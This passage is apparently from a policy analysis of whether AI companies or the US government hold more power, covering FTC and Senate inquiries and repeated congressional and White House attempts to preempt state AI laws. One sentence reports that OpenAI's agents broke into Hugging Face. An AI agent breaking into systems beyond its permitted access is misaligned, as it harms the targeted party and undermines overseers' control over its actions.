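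Unlike the accord, a subpoena legally requires its recipient to provide evidence, but the investigation may end without any penalty. The FTC's position is also mixed. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American industry's lead than with regulation. In July the commission had proposed a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted, which would help many of the companies it might investigate.

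Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. This shows that good relations with a Republican White House do not guarantee protection from Republicans in Congress. A senator can publicise his findings and use them to argue for a law, but he cannot fine a company. Hawley will also have less power to pursue the matter once Republicans lose control of the Senate in January. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan their own oversight, which will include how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

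These examples show that the government can hurt a particular company, but not that it can write rules the whole industry dislikes. In 2026 the federal government used its harshest powers against individual companies, while its general safety arrangements for frontier models stayed voluntary. The industry could therefore have considerable influence over policy even as officials punished one of its members. The threat of punishment may also lead companies to do more to cultivate friendly officials.

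Governments could lose leverage over AI companies as agencies and the public come to rely on AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Barnett classes company influence as reversible but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and he expects company influence to worsen the effects of that dependence. These are one researcher's judgements, but if he is right, selling AI to agencies could eventually protect companies more than lobbying them does.

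### The attempts in Congress to bar state AI laws

Preemption is a good test of both views. OpenAI, Google and the main technology trade groups wanted Congress to limit state AI laws, and so did the White House. If companies had captured federal AI policy, or if the administration could impose its will, a law should have passed by now. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's account of the industry side and its *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

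| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI regulation in Trump's budget package | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | New language from Republican lawmakers to stop states enforcing AI laws | No statute |
| December 2025 | Executive order setting up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws | In force, but it does not itself void any state law |
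| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft that would override state AI laws for three years | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | FTC proposal that federal law already overrides some state AI laws | The FTC asked for public comments |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would limit state rules for the largest developers | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand |

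The 99–1 vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the compromise collapsed because the ban did not have enough support. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a new Republican attempt four months later.

Each bill since then has proposed less. The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers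 from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze.

The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced on 23 July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed to turn this into "floor preemption", in which the federal law sets a minimum. For example, if the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, the July bill would block a Utah law that gave them three, while Trahan's version would let it stand. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

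So the critics' argument fails on this question, at least in Congress, partly because legislators do not need a developer's knowledge of its models to decide whether states should be able to regulate AI. State officials of both parties could tell them how a ban would harm their states. The companies also disagreed, and Anthropic lobbied against the 2025 ban. Officials would depend more on the industry for technical questions, such as which tests a developer must run before a release, so capture would be more likely there.

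Critics can reply that blocking laws is easier than passing them, and that the industry has done better at blocking. Congress has not passed comprehensive safety rules for frontier models. Some states have also retreated. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it but before any court ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Governor Jared Polis expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so he may have needed little persuading.

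In Utah, a House committee approved a frontier AI safety bill without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter shows that the administration can stop a state bill without help from Congress, but no public evidence shows that a company asked for the letter. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it. In Connecticut, CCIA asked the governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

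The idea that the government has more power than the companies does not explain the record much better. The administration could exclude Anthropic from Pentagon work and switch off the company's models for 18 days, but in 17 months of trying it could not get a preemption law through a Congress controlled by its own party. Its power over AI companies comes mostly from procurement and export laws, which give it no authority over how senators vote or what states enact. Companies that had concentrated on winning over the White House found that it could not give them what they most wanted from it.

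With Democrats about to control both chambers, the industry has begun to describe its aim more modestly. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at a panel on 1 December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies wanted a consistent national approach. Floor preemption would not give them that consistency, because each state could still add its own requirements. Fiefia, who spoke on the same panel, objected even to a temporary freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."
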